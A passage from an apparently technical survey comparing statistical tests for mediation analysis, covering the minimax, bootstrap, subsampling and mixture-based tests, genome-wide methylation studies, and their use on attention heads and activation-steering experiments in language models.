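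The suggested threshold is 2√n/log n, which is 9.2 for 1,000 prompts. The t statistic for an absent link stays around 1 in size however large the sample, while for a link with a fixed non-zero value it grows in proportion to √n. The threshold also grows, but more slowly than √n, so with enough data the test identifies the null case correctly.

The difficulty lies with links that are weak for the sample at hand. He and colleagues study these through local asymptotics, in which the links stay a fixed number of standard errors from zero as the sample grows. If those distances are h_a and h_b, the error in âb̂, in units of s_a·s_b, behaves like

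h_a·Z_b + h_b·Z_a + Z_a·Z_b

where Z_a and Z_b are independent standard normal variables. Their adaptive bootstrap would reproduce this distribution if the analyst could supply h_a and h_b. The actual test sets both to zero.

A large-sample calculation shows how much this can inflate the test's size. With 1,000 prompts, if a is three standard errors from zero and b = 0, both t statistics will be far below 9.2, so the test uses the double-null critical value of 2.18 for the product T_a·T_b. If T_a is 3, the test rejects whenever T_b exceeds 0.73 in absolute value, which happens 47% of the time. Averaged over the possible values of T_a, the size is about 43%. It rises further as the non-zero link gets stronger, until T_a starts to exceed 9.2.

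The simulations by He and colleagues did not reveal this because they set each link to either zero or 0.5. With 200 observations, a link of 0.5 lies about 7 standard errors from zero, above the threshold of 5.3. With 500, it lies about 11 standard errors from zero, above the threshold of 7.2. *Copula Structural Equation Models for Mediation Pathway Analysis* (Chen, Kundu and colleagues, 2025) reviews the method, presents software for it, and checks its size at the same link values with 500 observations. He and colleagues also describe a way to choose the threshold from the data with a second round of bootstrapping. The 43% figure does not apply to that version.

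Haixiang Zhang (2023), in *Efficient Adjusted Joint Significance Test and Sobel-Type Confidence Interval for Mediation Effect*, applies a similar idea without resampling. At the double null, the larger of the two p-values is below z with probability z², so its square is uniformly distributed, as a p-value should be. Zhang's test uses the squared p-value when both t statistics are below √n/log n, and the ordinary joint-significance p-value otherwise. When the squared p-value is used, a 5% test checks each link at the 22% level.

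For 1,000 prompts this threshold is 4.6. If one link is three standard errors from zero and the other is absent, the test squares the p-value in about 94% of samples, and its size is about 20%. The problem remains with more prompts. For 10,000 prompts the threshold is 10.9, and the size is about 22% when the nonzero link is five standard errors from zero.

Zhang proves that the size approaches alpha in each of the three null cases. The theorem is correct but only pointwise, because it holds the links fixed as the sample grows. A uniform guarantee would require the worst size over all possible links to approach alpha, and the calculation above shows that it does not. The minimax test does have a uniform guarantee, provided the normal approximation for the two estimates is uniformly accurate.

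Leibovici and Goldberg explain the weakness using a well-known example, Hodges' estimator. It estimates a mean by the average of n observations, but reports exactly zero when that average is within n^(−1/4) of zero. This works extremely well if the true mean is zero. With 10,000 observations of standard deviation 1, the cutoff is 0.1 and the standard error is 0.01. A true mean of 0.05 is then five standard errors from zero, yet the estimator still reports zero nearly every time. Procedures that first screen for the double null miss weak effects in the same way. This matters a great deal for networks because their links are more often weak than exactly zero.

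### The subsampling test

Roy, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Subsampling-based Tests in Mediation Analysis*, avoid the guess. They split the sample at random into K groups, compute the Sobel statistic in each, and use an ordinary t test to check whether the mean of these statistics is zero. The t test divides by the standard deviation observed across the groups, so it does not matter that the Sobel statistic's standard deviation is only half as large at the double null.

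They recommend setting K to half the square root of the sample size, rounded down, which gives 15 groups for 1,000 prompts. Because the result depends on how the data are split, they repeat the procedure for 500 random splits and combine the p-values. To do this, they convert each p-value p to tan(π(0.5 − p)), average the results, and compare the average with a Cauchy distribution.

Their theorem is also pointwise, but weak links should cause less trouble. If b = 0, T_b is equally likely to be positive or negative regardless of T_a. The Sobel statistic is then symmetric around zero, so the t test is correctly centred for any strength of a, and only the shape of the distribution departs from the normal. In simulations with 600 observations and non-zero links of only 0.1, Roy and colleagues found that the t test's size was closer to 5% than that of the Sobel, joint-significance or adaptive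 bootstrap tests, and that the adaptive bootstrap rejected too often. These figures average over a mixture of null cases, so they do not give the worst case.

### The dispute over interpretation

"The Emperor's New Tests" (Perlman and Wu, 1999) criticises tests that gain power over the likelihood-ratio test by adding implausible rejection regions. Miles and Chambaz accept that at least two of its objections apply to their minimax test. The test can reject when the estimates are very close to zero, and it can reject at a strict level but not at a looser one. For example, with p-values of 0.09 and 0.11, it rejects at level 0.04, because both fall between 0.08 and 0.12, but not at level 0.05, because 0.10 separates them. Miles and Chambaz propose a p-value that averages the test's decisions over all levels. Rejecting when this p-value is small ensures that any result rejected at a strict level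 is also rejected at looser ones. This loses some power, and the p-value's validity is a conjecture supported by simulation.

Berger replied to Perlman and Wu that they had given no criterion for how far from the null a rejection region should stay. This is a fair answer to the first objection. If the likelihood-ratio test sets the distance, it is 1.96 and the new test reduces to the likelihood-ratio test. Any smaller distance is a matter of choice. But keeping the rejection region away from the null does not fix a deeper problem with how the tests rank evidence. The table shows their decisions at level 0.05, with Zhang's test applied to 1,000 prompts.

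| T_a and T_b | Joint significance | Minimax | Truncated minimax, near-calibrated and ratio tests | Zhang's test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 and 0.02 | no | reject | no | no |
| 0.50 and 0.52 | no | reject | reject | no |
| 1.5 and 1.9 | no | no | no | reject |
| 1.5 and 4.7 | no | no | no | no |
| 2.2 and 2.3 | reject | reject | reject | reject |

The tests in the fourth column all reject at 0.50 and 0.52 but not at 1.5 and 1.9, where both links have stronger support. Zhang's test avoids that reversal, but it rejects at 1.5 and 1.9 and then stops rejecting when the second statistic rises to 4.7, because 4.7 crosses the threshold and the p-value is no longer squared.

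In *On the Optimality of the LR Test for Mediation* (2022), van Garderen and van Giersbergen call a test information coherent if stronger evidence never turns a rejection into a non-rejection, and size coherent if a rejection at one significance level implies rejection at all higher levels. Among tests that meet both requirements and treat the two links and their signs alike, joint significance is the most powerful, whatever the true strengths of the two links. They conclude that it is "simple and best", although they also built the near-calibrated test.

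No coherent test can have more power than joint significance. Suppose a coherent test at level 0.05 rejects when the t statistics have absolute values 1.5 and 1.9. It must then also reject whenever one absolute value is at least 1.5 and the other is at least 1.9. Now let b = 0 and let a be so strong that T_a always exceeds 1.9. The test falsely rejects whenever |T_b| is at least 1.5, which happens 13% of the time, more than the 5% allowed. The same reasoning rules out rejection at any point where either absolute value is below 1.96. Any test with more power must therefore sometimes reject the null on weaker evidence but not on stronger evidence.

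After a joint-significance rejection, the analyst can therefore say that evidence at least this strong would arise no more than 5% of the time if there were no mediation. If only an incoherent test rejects, the analyst can say just that the test's false-positive rate is at most 5%.

Miles and Chambaz tested whether working memory mediated an effect of cognitive therapy on self-esteem, using data from trials with 128 schizophrenia patients. The estimated indirect effect was tiny, at 0.04 standard deviations, and the joint-significance p-value, which is the larger of the two links' p-values, was 0.115. The minimax, truncated and near-calibrated tests rejected the null, but the three Bayes-risk tests did not. The minimax test could have rejected only if the smaller p-value was also between 0.10 and 0.115. It would not have rejected if that p-value had been 0.02, even though the evidence for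 that link would have been stronger.

The subsampling test can also disagree with the full-sample evidence. Roy and colleagues applied it to 82 cancer survivors to test whether fatty acids mediate the effect of the drug metformin on inflammation. For acetic acid and C-reactive protein, the joint-significance p-value was 0.76 and the subsampling p-value was 0.09. For valeric acid and the same protein, they were 0.17 and 0.04.

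### What the tests require

The minimax, Bayes-risk and near-calibrated tests need the estimates of the two links to be jointly normal and uncorrelated, as they are in large samples when the regression equations are correct. In small samples the normal approximation can make these tests reject slightly too often. Miles and Chambaz corrected this in simulations with 50 observations by using the t distribution instead.

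Zero correlation matters because the minimax test rejects when the two p-values agree closely. A correlation of 0.5 between the estimates would raise its size at the double null only to about 0.06, but as the correlation approaches 1, the p-values coincide and the test rejects almost every time. The joint significance test keeps its level under any correlation. Zhang's test and the subsampling test also rely on independence, the first to justify squaring the p-value and the second for its limiting distribution.

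These tests also require the effect to be a product of two quantities. Miles and Chambaz show that it is still a product when the mediator's effect on the outcome depends on the exposure, provided the equations are linear apart from that interaction. For the NIE, b becomes the mediator's effect at X = 1. Effects through several mediators can be sums of products, which these tests do not handle.

None of the tests corrects for confounding. Miles and Chambaz warn that the gain in power is greatest when effects are small relative to their standard errors, which is also when a little confounding is most harmful. In the schizophrenia data, joint significance and all the new tests rejected the null after adjustment for a larger set of patient characteristics, but none did without adjustment.

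### Choosing a test for an attention head

Readers will take the claim "this head mediates the behaviour" to mean that the head responds to the input and that the output responds to the head. Joint significance supports this claim because it requires evidence for both links. The minimax and near-calibrated tests do not support it, because they can reject when both p-values are about 0.6. Their extra power is also easy to match with more data. When both links are one standard error from zero, doubling the number of prompts raises the power of joint significance from 2.9% to 8.6%, which exceeds the minimax test's 7.0% on the original sample.

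In a first screen, a researcher only wants a list of heads worth patching, so a false lead means some extra computation, and the list's odd ordering near zero matters less. The truncated minimax test suits this use because its size never exceeds 0.05 in large samples and it works as is at the strict levels needed to search hundreds of heads. Using it on recorded activations still requires nearly uncorrelated estimates and no serious confounding. The subsampling test is a reasonable alternative when the sample is large enough to split.

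The adaptive bootstrap with its default threshold and Zhang's test are poor choices for either purpose unless every non-zero link is known to be strong. Otherwise, a head with one moderately weak link and one absent link can pass a nominal 5% screen at least 20% of the time. Whichever screen the researcher uses, the joint-significance test that follows should run on fresh prompts, because chance will have inflated the estimates of some heads that pass.

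## Simulations and genome studies: one mediator and thousands

The calculations so far assume samples large enough for the t statistics to be normal. To check the tests in smaller samples, a researcher can run a simulation, which means fixing the true values of a and b, generating thousands of artificial samples, and counting how often each test rejects. In *Testing for the indirect effect under the null for genome-wide mediation analyses*, Miles and Chambaz summarise two such comparisons of the older tests, by MacKinnon and colleagues (2002) and by Barfield and colleagues (2017). In both, every test had too little power in some settings or too many false rejections in others, and the joint significance test did best overall.

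### One mediator at a time

*Inference in group sequential designs with causal mechanisms* reports false rejection rates from a simulated trial with up to 191 people in each of two arms. These are the rates when the mediator's error has a standard deviation of 1:

| a | b | Sobel | Joint significance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.0002 | 0.0018 |
| 0.14 | 0 | 0.0015 | 0.0134 |
| 0.39 | 0 | 0.0201 | 0.0495 |
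| 0.59 | 0 | 0.0366 | 0.0487 |
| 0 | 0.14 | 0.0088 | 0.0363 |
| 0 | 0.39 | 0.0443 | 0.0514 |

With this many people the standard error of â is about 0.10, so a = 0.14 lies 1.4 standard errors from zero. The large-sample formula for joint significance predicts a size of 0.014 there, and the simulation gave 0.0134. The Sobel test's size approaches 0.05 only when the link is much stronger. At a = 0.39, nearly four standard errors from zero, it rejects only 2% of the time.

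Fritz and MacKinnon (2007) worked out how many participants a study needs for 80% power. When both links are 0.39, a medium effect by psychologists' conventions, the joint significance test needs 74 participants and a bootstrap test needs 78. If the exposure and both errors have a standard deviation of 1, the large-sample formula for joint significance gives 68 participants for these links and 526 for two small links of 0.14.

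*A Moderated Mediation Model of Maternal Perinatal Stress, Anxiety, Infant Perceptions* justifies its sample size with another of Fritz and MacKinnon's figures, 71 participants for the bias-corrected bootstrap. This bootstrap shifts the percentile interval to correct for bias in the resampled estimates. To have its small advantage over joint significance, it must either exceed its level or be incoherent.

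Miles and Chambaz compared the newer tests on 100,000 simulated samples of 50 observations for each setting. When they held one link at 0.2 and strengthened the other, the power of every test levelled off just under 30%. A link of 0.2 lies 1.4 standard errors from zero in samples of this size and is significant 29% of the time, which caps the power however strong the other link is. With both links at 0.2, the large-sample formulas give power of about 12% for the minimax test and 9% for joint significance. When one link was absent, the false rejection rates of all the tests except Sobel's had converged by the time the other link reached 0.55, or 3.9 standard errors. The newer tests therefore differ from joint significance only over a fairly narrow range of weak links.

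A simulation shows how a test performs only at the link strengths it includes. The simulations by He and colleagues include only strong links, as does Zhang's illustration of the adjusted joint-significance test, which uses links of 0 and 0.25 in samples of 1,000. At that sample size, a link of 0.25 is nearly eight standard errors from zero, well above the test's threshold of 4.6, so the illustration does not cover the range in which the test rejects too often.

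Tofighi and Kelley cite a 2008 study by Williams and MacKinnon in which several interval methods, including two bootstraps, had worse error rates with two mediators in sequence than with one. *Bootstrap Model-Based Constrained Optimization Tests of Indirect Effects* simulated the same two-mediator chain 1,000 times per condition. With normal errors and 50 observations, likelihood-ratio tests rejected the null too rarely, and interval-based tests rejected it even less often. Both kinds of test improved in larger samples.

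On real data, the result can depend on the choice of test. In Miles and Chambaz's schizophrenia data, the estimated total effect of the therapy on self-esteem was 0.70 points on a scale where patients scored between 17 and 50. The estimated indirect effect through working memory was 0.29 points, or 41% of the total. The p-value for the indirect effect was 0.256 with the Sobel test and 0.039 with the minimax test. Four of the nine tests they applied rejected the null.

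Miles and Chambaz ran all nine tests to illustrate the methods, and they advise choosing one in advance. A researcher who ran them all and reported the most favourable result would reject a true null more than 5% of the time. The 41% is also weak evidence, because its denominator, the total effect, was not significant.

### Why thousands of tests make the problem worse

Much of the recent work on mediation tests comes from genetics. DNA carries chemical marks called methyl groups at hundreds of thousands of sites, and smoking, ageing and illness can alter them. A researcher may want to know which sites mediate the effect of smoking on lung function. Each site is a candidate mediator, and researchers usually fit the two equations of the linear model separately for each site.

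With 100,000 candidates, testing each at the 5% level could produce thousands of false positives. The Bonferroni correction divides the level by the number of tests, here giving 0.0000005. This keeps the family-wise error rate, the probability of at least one false positive, at or below 5%. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure instead limits the false discovery rate, the expected share of false positives among the rejections. It finds the largest k for which at least k candidates have p-values below 0.05k/100,000 and rejects the null for those candidates.

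Most methylation sites probably have neither link (the double null), and Barfield and colleagues warn that the common tests are overly conservative in this case. At the double null, the false positive rate of the joint significance test is the square of its level. After a Bonferroni correction for 100,000 tests, 100,000 double nulls would produce 0.000000025 false positives on average, although the correction would allow 0.05. This unneeded strictness greatly reduces the test's power.

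Having many candidates also makes a remedy possible. Researchers can use the thousands of p-values to estimate how common each null case is, even though they cannot tell from one sample which case holds for a single mediator.

### The null distribution of the larger p-value

Let p00 be the share of candidates with neither link, p01 the share with only b, and p10 the share with only a. Suppose for now that there are no real mediators, so the three shares add up to 1. Suppose also that every existing link is strong enough to be significant at any cut-off.

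Consider the probability that the larger of a candidate's two p-values falls below t. If both links are absent and the estimates are independent, it is t². If one link is present, its p-value is always below t, so only the absent link matters and the probability is t. Averaging over the candidates gives

P(larger p-value below t) = p00·t² + (p01 + p10)·t

Joint significance uses a cut-off of t = 0.05 whatever the shares are. An analyst who knows the shares can instead solve for the t that makes the whole expression equal 0.05. If p00 is 0.9 and the other two shares sum to 0.1, the equation is 0.9t² + 0.1t = 0.05, which gives t = 0.187. For a real mediator with both links two standard errors from zero, this higher cut-off raises power from 27% to 57%.

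However, the 5% is now an average over all the candidates. A double null passes with probability 0.187², or 3.5%, while a candidate with one strong link passes 18.7% of the time. This may be acceptable for compiling a list of sites to follow up, but it is a poor basis for a claim about any particular site. False positives are most likely where one link is strong, and half of the evidence for such a site looks convincing.

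At strict levels the gain depends heavily on p00. If 99.8% of candidates are double nulls and 0.2% have one link, the cut-off for a rate of 0.0000005 is 0.00022, about 450 times looser than Bonferroni's. If p00 were 0.9, it would be only about ten times looser.

### HDMT, JT-comp and DACT

Dai, Stanford and LeBlanc (2022) built HDMT (high-dimensional mediation testing) on this mixture. They estimate the shares from the p-values. An absent link has a p-value above 0.5 half the time, and a strong link almost never does. They therefore double the share of candidates whose p-value for a is above 0.5 to estimate the share that lack a, and multiply the share with both p-values above 0.5 by four to estimate p00.

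Small errors in the estimated shares matter at strict levels. In the example with 0.2% single-link candidates, an estimate that missed them entirely would set the cut-off at 0.0007, and the false-positive rate could reach 3.8 times its nominal value. Weak links cause a related error because the formula assumes that existing links are significant at every cut-off, and weak ones are not. HDMT includes a correction that estimates how often existing links are significant at each cut-off.

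Huang (2019), in *Genome-wide analyses of sparse mediation effects under composite null hypotheses*, avoids estimating the shares. The test, JT-comp, uses the product T_a·T_b, which has a known distribution under the double null. If one link is present and its strength varies symmetrically around zero across candidates, the product has approximately the same distribution, stretched by a factor that depends on how much the strengths vary. Strong links also increase the variance of the t statistics across candidates, so the test uses that variance to correct for the stretching.

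The correction is an approximation that works only if the links are few and weak. Du, Zhou and colleagues (2022), in *Methods for Large-scale Single Mediator Hypothesis Testing*, repeat Huang's advice to check that both variances are below 1.5. If a tenth of the candidates had a link five standard errors from zero, the variance would be 3.5. A larger sample increases the variance further, because it puts every non-zero link more standard errors from zero.

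Liu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *Large-Scale Hypothesis Testing for Causal Mediation Effects*, propose DACT, the divide-aggregate composite-null test. It computes the p-value that would be right in each null case and averages the three, weighted by the estimated shares:

DACT = p01·(p-value for a) + p10·(p-value for b) + p00·(larger p-value)²

For shares of 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05 and a candidate with p-values of 0.001 for a and 0.2 for b, joint significance gives 0.2, HDMT gives 0.056 and DACT gives 0.046. DACT's average of p-values is itself a p-value only when one share is close to 1. In other cases, DACT estimates the null distribution from the bulk of the candidates. Du and colleagues consider the accuracy of that estimate unclear and advise caution when all three shares are well below 1.

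### Simulations with 100,000 mediators

Du and colleagues tested these methods on 100,000 simulated mediators in samples of 200, 500 and 1,000 people. They also added Sobel-comp, which applies the mixture correction to the Sobel statistic. Miles and Chambaz repeated one of the settings 2,000 times and included the minimax test. That setting had 200 people and weak links, and 99.8% of the candidates had neither link. The table gives the actual false-positive rate divided by the nominal one, so 1 is ideal.

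| Test | Cut-off 0.001 | Cut-off 0.00001 | Cut-off 0.0000005 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint significance | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Minimax | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.91 |
| HDMT | 1.02 | 1.17 | 2.11 |
| Sobel-comp | 0.89 | 1.04 | 2.32 |
| JT-comp | 1.11 | 3.02 | 15.19 |
| DACT | 1.47 | 6.54 | 22.65 |

At the Bonferroni cut-off, the strictest, only joint significance and the minimax test keep their false-positive rates within the nominal level. The minimax test's 0.91 is within sampling error of 1. The minimax test does not require an estimate of the shares, so errors in estimating them cannot affect it.

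When Du and colleagues divided the candidates almost equally among the three null cases, HDMT was the only mixture-based method that stayed at its nominal level in every setting. Roy and Zhang, however, report that HDMT and DACT control the false discovery rate poorly in several settings, including those with many real mediators. The two findings are compatible because Du and colleagues' test of false positives included no real mediators.

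Du and colleagues also compared the methods at the same true false discovery rate. They knew which mediators were real in their simulation, so they could choose each method's cut-off to make that rate 5%. HDMT and joint significance then had identical power, because HDMT's p-value always rises with the larger of the two p-values and so leaves the ranking of the candidates unchanged. HDMT's gains in power therefore come from moving the cut-off, not from getting more evidence out of the data.

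Roy and Zhang do change the ranking. They model the estimates of a and b as a mixture of four groups, three for the null cases and one for real mediators, and fit the size and spread of each group to the data. Each candidate then gets a local false discovery rate, which is the estimated probability that it belongs to a null group given its two estimates. The method accepts candidates in order, starting with the lowest probability, as long as the average probability among those accepted stays below 5%. If most real effects in the data are positive, two positive estimates are stronger evidence of mediation than two negative ones of the same size. In their simulations, the method has more power than HDMT and DACT and controls false discoveries better, though this advantage depends on the fitted mixture being roughly right.

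### Screening before testing

Several procedures surveyed by He and colleagues discard most candidates before testing the rest. In a simple version, the analyst keeps a candidate if the smaller of its two p-values is below a cut-off c, then applies the joint significance test to those kept, with a Bonferroni correction only for the number kept.

Suppose all 100,000 candidates are double nulls and c is 0.0005. About 100 survive, since each candidate has two chances to pass. The Bonferroni cut-off for 100 tests is 0.0005, which is a thousand times the cut-off for 100,000 tests.

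The same p-values can be used for screening and testing without raising the false-positive rate above its nominal level, if the candidates are independent and the final cut-off t is no larger than c. Take a candidate with a = 0, and let G(t) be the probability that its p-value for b is below t. It passes the final test with probability t·G(t), and it survives the screen with probability at least G(c), which is no smaller than G(t). If it survives the screen, it therefore passes the final test with probability at most t.

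The screen removes double nulls but keeps nearly every candidate with one strong link, so it saves little when such candidates are common. He and colleagues also note that these procedures do not directly give a p-value for each candidate.

### What the methods found in methylation data

Du and colleagues looked for methylation sites that mediate the effect of education on HbA1c, a measure of average blood sugar. They tested 228,088 sites, chosen to be at most weakly correlated, in 963 people. HDMT and JT-comp found the same two sites, and DACT found those and two more. One of the shared sites is in SOCS3, a gene involved in insulin signalling, and the other is in RIN3. Each accounted for an estimated 17% or 18% of the effect.

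The HDMT p-values and the estimated shares imply that the larger p-values for these sites were at least 0.0000007 and 0.00000026. Both exceed the Bonferroni cut-off of 0.00000022, so joint significance would have missed these sites. The discoveries therefore depend on the estimated mixture. The estimated shares were 0.872 for neither link, 0.032 for b alone and 0.052 for a alone, which leaves 4.4% of the sites, about 10,000, as real mediators. Either nearly all of these were too weak to detect, or the shares were inaccurate. Because methylation and blood sugar were measured at the same time, Du and colleagues claim only a statistical association, not causal mediation.

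Huang searched for sites that mediate the effect of socioeconomic adversity on body fat. JT-comp found four at a false discovery rate below 20%, while existing methods found none. At that rate, an average of up to one in five discoveries may be false.

Liu and colleagues examined smoking, lung function and 484,613 sites in men from eastern Massachusetts, and Miles and Chambaz reanalysed the summary statistics. When the minimax test and joint significance used the same correction, they identified the same sites: four with a Bonferroni correction, and those four plus a fifth with a conservative version of the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure. Miles and Chambaz nevertheless conclude that the minimax test identified more sites than joint significance.

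DACT found the same five sites and 14 others. Miles and Chambaz doubt the 14, partly because earlier research does not appear to link them to smoking or lung cancer. That is weak evidence against a new discovery, and the simulation results are a better reason for doubt. For 19 discoveries, the Benjamini–Hochberg cut-off is about two in a million, which should produce roughly one false positive among all the sites. In Miles and Chambaz's simulation, DACT's false-positive rate was 6.5 times too high at ten in a million and 16.5 times too high at one in a million. Inflation in that range would produce 6 to 16 false positives here. This estimate is rough because the simulated samples had only 200 people.

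*An efficient testing procedure for high dimensional mediators* also studies smoking and lung function. It screens the sites, uses a joint regression to select among those that pass, and applies DACT to the selected sites. It reports three sites, none of which is among the five that the minimax and joint-significance tests agree on.

### A truncated test for 100 hypotheses

Miles and Chambaz propose a compromise for studies with many tests. For 100 hypotheses, the Bonferroni level is 0.0005, so the minimax test divides the range of p-values into 2,000 parts and rejects when the two links' p-values fall in the same part. They then discard any rejection in which either link fails an ordinary test at the 5% level. Both links of every reported mediator are therefore individually significant, though not necessarily after correction for multiple testing.

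This test has 100 times the worst-case power of the joint-significance test with a Bonferroni correction, because 100 of the 2,000 parts lie below 0.05. But the worst case occurs when both links are close to zero, and there the power rises only from 0.000025% to 0.0025%. When both links are three standard errors from zero, a large-sample calculation gives a power of 9.9% for the corrected joint-significance test and about 11% for the truncated test.

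The rule is also incoherent in the same way as the original. It rejects when the p-values are 0.0301 and 0.0304, but not when they are 0.0006 and 0.0041. A list of heads chosen this way would be hard to defend.

### The 144 heads of GPT-2 small

Suppose a researcher applies joint significance at the 5% level to each of GPT-2 small's 144 heads. If every head is a double null, the expected number of false positives is 144 × 0.0025 = 0.36. If every head has exactly one strong link, the expected number is 144 × 0.05 = 7.2. The researcher does not know in advance which case applies, and so cannot tell whether to expect almost no spurious heads or about seven.

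Loosening the cut-off based on a wrong guess is worse. At 0.22, the correct cut-off if all heads are double nulls, the second case would yield 32 false positives. Zhang's test has a similar weakness, although Zhang recommends it for small sets of hypotheses like this one. Suppose each head has one link three standard errors from zero and no other link, and the researcher uses 1,000 prompts and the Bonferroni correction. Each head then passes the test 1.3% of the time instead of the permitted 0.035%. If the heads were independent, the probability of at least one false positive would be 84% instead of the intended 5%.

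HDMT is poorly suited to this problem because 144 heads give too few p-values to estimate the shares precisely. If p00 is 0.9 and the heads are independent, the estimate of p00 based on p-values above 0.5 has a standard error of about 0.14, which is larger than the share of single-link heads. With GPT-2 small's 36,864 neurons, the standard error would be about 0.009. The method is more plausible for neurons, though many of them will have links that are weak rather than absent.

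Researchers who study networks also have less need for these methods because they can generate more prompts. With a Bonferroni correction for 144 heads, joint significance has 80% power when both links are about 4.8 standard errors from zero, compared with 3.2 for a single test. The corrected test therefore needs about 2.3 times as many prompts to reach the same power, but its guarantee requires no assumption about how many heads are double nulls.

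### Candidates that vary together

Dependence among the tests doesn't change the expected counts of 0.36 and 7.2, but it does change the spread around them. All 144 tests use the same prompts and logit differences, and the heads read overlapping information from the residual stream, so a run of unusual prompts can make many heads look significant at once. An average of seven false positives could therefore come from many samples with almost none and a few with dozens. Bonferroni's guarantee holds under any dependence, but the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure's guarantee is less general. Strong dependence also makes the shares in the mixture methods harder to estimate.

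Dependence also affects the estimates themselves. Shi, Chen and Wang (2026), in *Factor-Adjusted Multiple Testing for High-Dimensional Individual Mediation Effects*, attribute much of the correlation between mediators to a few hidden factors and remove it in four steps:

1. They regress each mediator on the exposure and keep the residuals.
2. They extract the main shared patterns from the residuals by principal component analysis, and subtract them to leave the part specific to each mediator.
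3. They regress the outcome on the exposure, the shared patterns and all the specific parts together. They use a penalised regression because there may be more mediators than people, and then correct the bias that the penalty introduces.
4. They combine each mediator's p-values for a and b by joint significance and control the false discovery rate.

The theory allows strong correlation as long as a small number of factors accounts for most of it. In a network, these factors might be sentence length or template, which affect many heads at once. But if two heads do almost the same thing on every prompt, subtracting what they share leaves little variation for estimating either one's effect.

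### Heads that feed other heads

Shi and colleagues' joint regression also changes the meaning of b to the effect of one mediator with all the others held fixed, which matters if some mediators influence others. Du and colleagues warn that none of their six methods works when mediators are correlated, because one mediator may then confound another's link to the outcome. Miles and Chambaz state that testing many mediators requires the true mediators not to affect one another. A layered network violates this requirement by design. In the running example, S-inhibition heads affect the output largely by changing where the name mover heads attend.

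A linear model with two heads shows the consequences. Let M1 be an S-inhibition head and M2 a name mover:

M1 = a1·X + u1

M2 = a2·X + d·M1 + u2

Y = c·X + b1·M1 + b2·M2 + v

We omit the constants, and the errors are independent. If we regress Y on X and M1 alone, the coefficient of M1 is b1 + d·b2. This coefficient includes the effect through the name mover, so it correctly measures everything M1 carries.

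The same regression is biased for M2, because M1 influences both M2 and Y. When u1 and u2 have equal variance, the coefficient of M2 is b2 + b1·d/(d² + 1). With b1 = 1, d = 1 and b2 = 0, it equals 0.5, although M2 has no effect on the output. If a1 is non-zero and a2 is zero, M2 still responds to X through M1, so given enough prompts, any of the tests will wrongly classify M2 as a mediator.

Putting both heads into one regression fixes the estimate for M2, but the coefficient for M1 is now b1, the part of M1's effect that bypasses M2. If the S-inhibition head works entirely through the name mover, b1 is zero and the joint regression will show no mediation by M1, even though the head is essential to the behaviour.

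The effects of the two heads do not add up to a total either. The effect through M1 is a1·(b1 + d·b2), and the effect through M2 is (a2 + d·a1)·b2. Both include the route from X through M1 and M2 to Y, so their sum counts a1·d·b2 twice.

Miles and Chambaz mention that when the exposure in a medical study affects a confounder, an analyst can calculate bounds on the indirect effect or estimate only the part of the effect that does not pass through the confounder. Both approaches require measurements of every such confounder. In genetics, researchers also often do not know which sites influence which. Interpretability researchers, however, can record every activation and know the causal order from the layers. To estimate b for a head, they can in principle adjust for everything in earlier layers and nothing in later ones.

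The layers before head 9.9 contain 108 heads, each of which outputs 64 numbers at every word, as well as the neurons between them. Besides sample size, a second obstacle is that the network is deterministic, so these earlier activations together fix the output of head 9.9 exactly. If the researcher adjusts for too few of them, b remains confounded. Adjusting for all of them leaves no variation in the head's output, and recorded data then cannot identify b.

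## Regression studies: mediation fitted to a language model's recorded data

Some researchers have nevertheless fitted mediation models to data recorded from language models. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) come closest to the classical product-of-coefficients method in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*. They asked whether a model's confidence in its answer determines whether the model answers.

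### Confidence and abstention

Their mediation analysis used Gemma 3 27B, an open-weight model from Google, and 500 multiple-choice questions, each with four possible answers and an option to abstain. To change the model's confidence, they used activation steering, which adds a fixed vector to the residual stream. The vector was the average residual stream on 25 other questions where the model strongly preferred its answer to abstaining, minus the average on another 25 where it barely did. As the steering strength rose from −2 to 2, the abstention rate fell from 66.5% to 7.0%.

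The exposure X is the steering strength, and the outcome Y is whether the model abstains. The analysis has two parallel mediators, neither of which influences the other. The first, the confidence shift, is the change that steering makes to the probability of the best answer, minus the change it makes to the probability of abstaining. The second, the policy shift, is meant to capture a change in how the model acts on a given level of confidence. To compute it, Kumaran and colleagues fitted two curves that predict abstention from the best answer's probability, one without steering and one with it, and took their difference.

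| Mediator | Link a | Link b | Indirect effect (95% interval) | Reported share of total effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence shift | 0.11 | −5.15 | −0.55 (−0.65 to −0.47) | 67.1% |
| Policy shift | −0.0038 | 56.6 | −0.22 (−0.24 to −0.19) | 26.2% |

The total effect is −0.82 and the direct effect is −0.32, both in log-odds of abstaining per unit of steering strength. The direct effect is 39% of the total, so the three shares add up to 132%. The sum exceeds 100% because the equation for Y is logistic, and adding a predictor to a logistic regression changes the other coefficients even without confounding. Kumaran and colleagues acknowledge that the effects do not sum to the total. If we divide by the sum of the three effects instead, the confidence shift accounts for 50%.

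Each question appears in the data under eight steering strengths, so its observations are not independent. The intervals come from a cluster bootstrap, which resamples whole questions with all their observations. The standard errors for the a links also allow for this clustering. The bootstrap's failure at the double null does not matter here because both links are strong. When Kumaran and colleagues controlled for question difficulty, link a of the confidence shift was about 80 standard errors from zero and link b about 15, as calculated from their intervals. With this control, the confidence shift's share of the total effect rose slightly, to 71.0%.

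The analysis is weak because Kumaran and colleagues computed both mediators from the same model output probabilities that determine the outcome. They set only the steering strength. The model picks the most probable option, so it abstains exactly when abstaining is more probable than the best answer. Let g be the best answer's probability minus the probability of abstaining, without steering, and let M1, the confidence shift, be the change in that gap. The model then abstains exactly when g + M1 is negative. The average gap was 0.12, so on a typical question the model abstains once M1 falls below −0.12.

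A strongly negative b for the confidence shift was therefore almost guaranteed. The policy shift has a similar problem, since its curves are fitted to the same abstentions it is supposed to explain. The experiment shows that steering changes abstention, but the mediation analysis cannot show that an internal confidence signal carries the effect, because neither mediator is internal. The steering vector may also contain a direct tendency to abstain, since it was built by contrasting answering with abstaining.

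Another of their results avoids this circularity. They measured GPT-4o's confidence in a separate run with no option to abstain, then used it to predict abstention when the option was available. The probability of abstaining was about 12 percentage points lower for each additional 0.1 of confidence. This is better evidence of a link between confidence and abstention, but it is only observational.

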